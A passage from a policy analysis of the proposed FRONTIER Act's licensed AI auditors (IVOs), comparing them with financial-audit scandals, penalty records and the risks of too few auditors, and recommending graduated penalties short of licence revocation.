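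Auditors can also corrupt an inspection. KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which of its audits the board would inspect. KPMG staff then improved the working papers for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An inspector of AI auditors would recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors, so it would need to keep strictly secret which audits it planned to inspect and require departing staff to wait before joining an auditor.

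Politics can also weaken an inspector. In 2025 the House passed a plan to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, but Senate budget rules kept the plan out of the final law. The board entered 2026 with a new chairman, several new members and a budget about 9% smaller than the year before. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act might be more exposed to political pressure, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint them. The PCAOB gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, whereas the fees in the FRONTIER Act cover only the cost of registering developers. Congress would have to fund the oversight of IVOs separately, and could later withdraw that funding.

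### Penalties on failed auditors

The penalties that auditors have actually paid vary enormously, and they don't closely follow the size of the client's collapse.

| Auditor and client | Who acted | Payment | Effect on the right to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prager Metis, FTX | SEC, 2024 | $745,000 | Restrictions on new clients |
| EY Germany, Wirecard | German audit regulator, 2023 | €500,000 | No new audits of listed companies, banks or insurers for two years |
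| KPMG UK, Carillion | UK audit regulator, 2023 | £21 million | None |
| PwC's Chinese firm, Evergrande | Chinese authorities, 2024 | 441 million yuan (about $62 million) | Six-month suspension |
| BF Borgers, several hundred clients | SEC, 2024 | $14 million, including the owner's share | Permanent ban from SEC work |
| PwC US, Colonial Bank | US deposit insurer's lawsuit, 2019 | $335 million | None |

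The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Prager Metis had audited its accounts. The SEC alleged that the firm lacked the necessary experience and did not understand the risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda Research, a trading firm under the same owner. Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying this and paid a $745,000 penalty, less than 0.01% of the missing money. It paid another $1.2 million over separate breaches of independence, including getting clients to agree to cover its losses.

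The hypothetical auditor described earlier faced a 5% chance of exposure, so honesty became more profitable only if the penalty exceeded $24 million. Prager Metis paid far less, even in both cases combined. A firm caught in a scandal also loses clients and pays lawyers, but a fine that small gives other auditors little reason to turn down a difficult, well-paying client.

By far the largest payment came from a lawsuit. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, sued PwC for missing a fraud involving Colonial Bank and recovered more than five times the largest fine in the table. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would block a comparable claim against an IVO after a catastrophe, and the bill does not fine IVOs instead. An IVO that knowingly lied to officials might break the general federal law against false statements, but for ordinary carelessness it would risk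 little beyond its licence and reputation.

### When there are too few auditors

The threat of losing a licence deters auditors only if the regulator would really revoke one. In another hypothetical example, the market has five very large developers and three IVOs, each able to handle two clients. If the Under Secretary revokes one IVO's licence, the other two can serve only four developers. Under the bill, the fifth could then face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, even if it had done nothing wrong. If its search took 200 days, the penalties could reach $200 million.

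The bill delays the first deadline until the Under Secretary has licensed an IVO with room for a client, but it provides no grace period if that capacity later disappears. The Attorney General could decide not to sue. The Under Secretary could also avoid the problem by never making the finding that requires revocation, since the bill doesn't require any official to look for grounds to make it.

The threat of losing its licence deters an IVO less if it doubts that the Under Secretary would revoke it. Suppose an IVO expects to earn $15 million from its licence, and honestly reporting a serious fault would cost it $3 million in expected future business. If exposure always led to revocation, hiding the fault would cost the IVO more than reporting it whenever the chance of exposure was above 20%. If the IVO thought the Under Secretary would revoke the licence only half the time, the chance of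 exposure would have to be above 40%. If it thought revocation would follow only one time in six, even certain exposure would cost it $2.5 million on average, which is less than the $3 million cost of reporting, so no amount of inspection would be enough to deter it.

Company auditing already has so few large firms that authorities may hesitate to impose a penalty that could destroy one. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors deferred criminal charges that might have destroyed the firm. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the four largest firms to three so soon after Arthur Andersen's collapse. The SEC could ban BF Borgers outright because its clients, mostly small companies, could turn to many other firms.

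Strict oversight can also push auditors out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after Congress tightened the rules in 2002. The firms that left were generally worse, and their former clients got better audits from the replacements. That result depended on there being plenty of replacements. If two of three AI auditors left, the remaining one could charge much higher fees, and the regulator could hardly punish it without risking the loss of the last auditor.

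The government could do the missing work itself, but it would need the staff in place beforehand. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review certain models before release, usually within 30 days, but would let the developer release the model if the government missed its deadline. Applying a similar default to a developer that had lost its IVO would reward delay, while automatically banning its releases would punish it for its auditor's failure.

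It would be better to give the regulator penalties that do not close the auditor. It could fine an IVO, remove the people responsible for bad work or, as the German regulator did with EY, stop it from taking new clients. If an IVO had to lose its licence, it could keep working for perhaps six months under another body's supervision while its clients looked for a replacement. Developers' fines would not accrue during that time, but a second team would repeat the most important tests. An IVO that had deliberately lied should not get this extra time, even if that left a developer without an assessment for a while.
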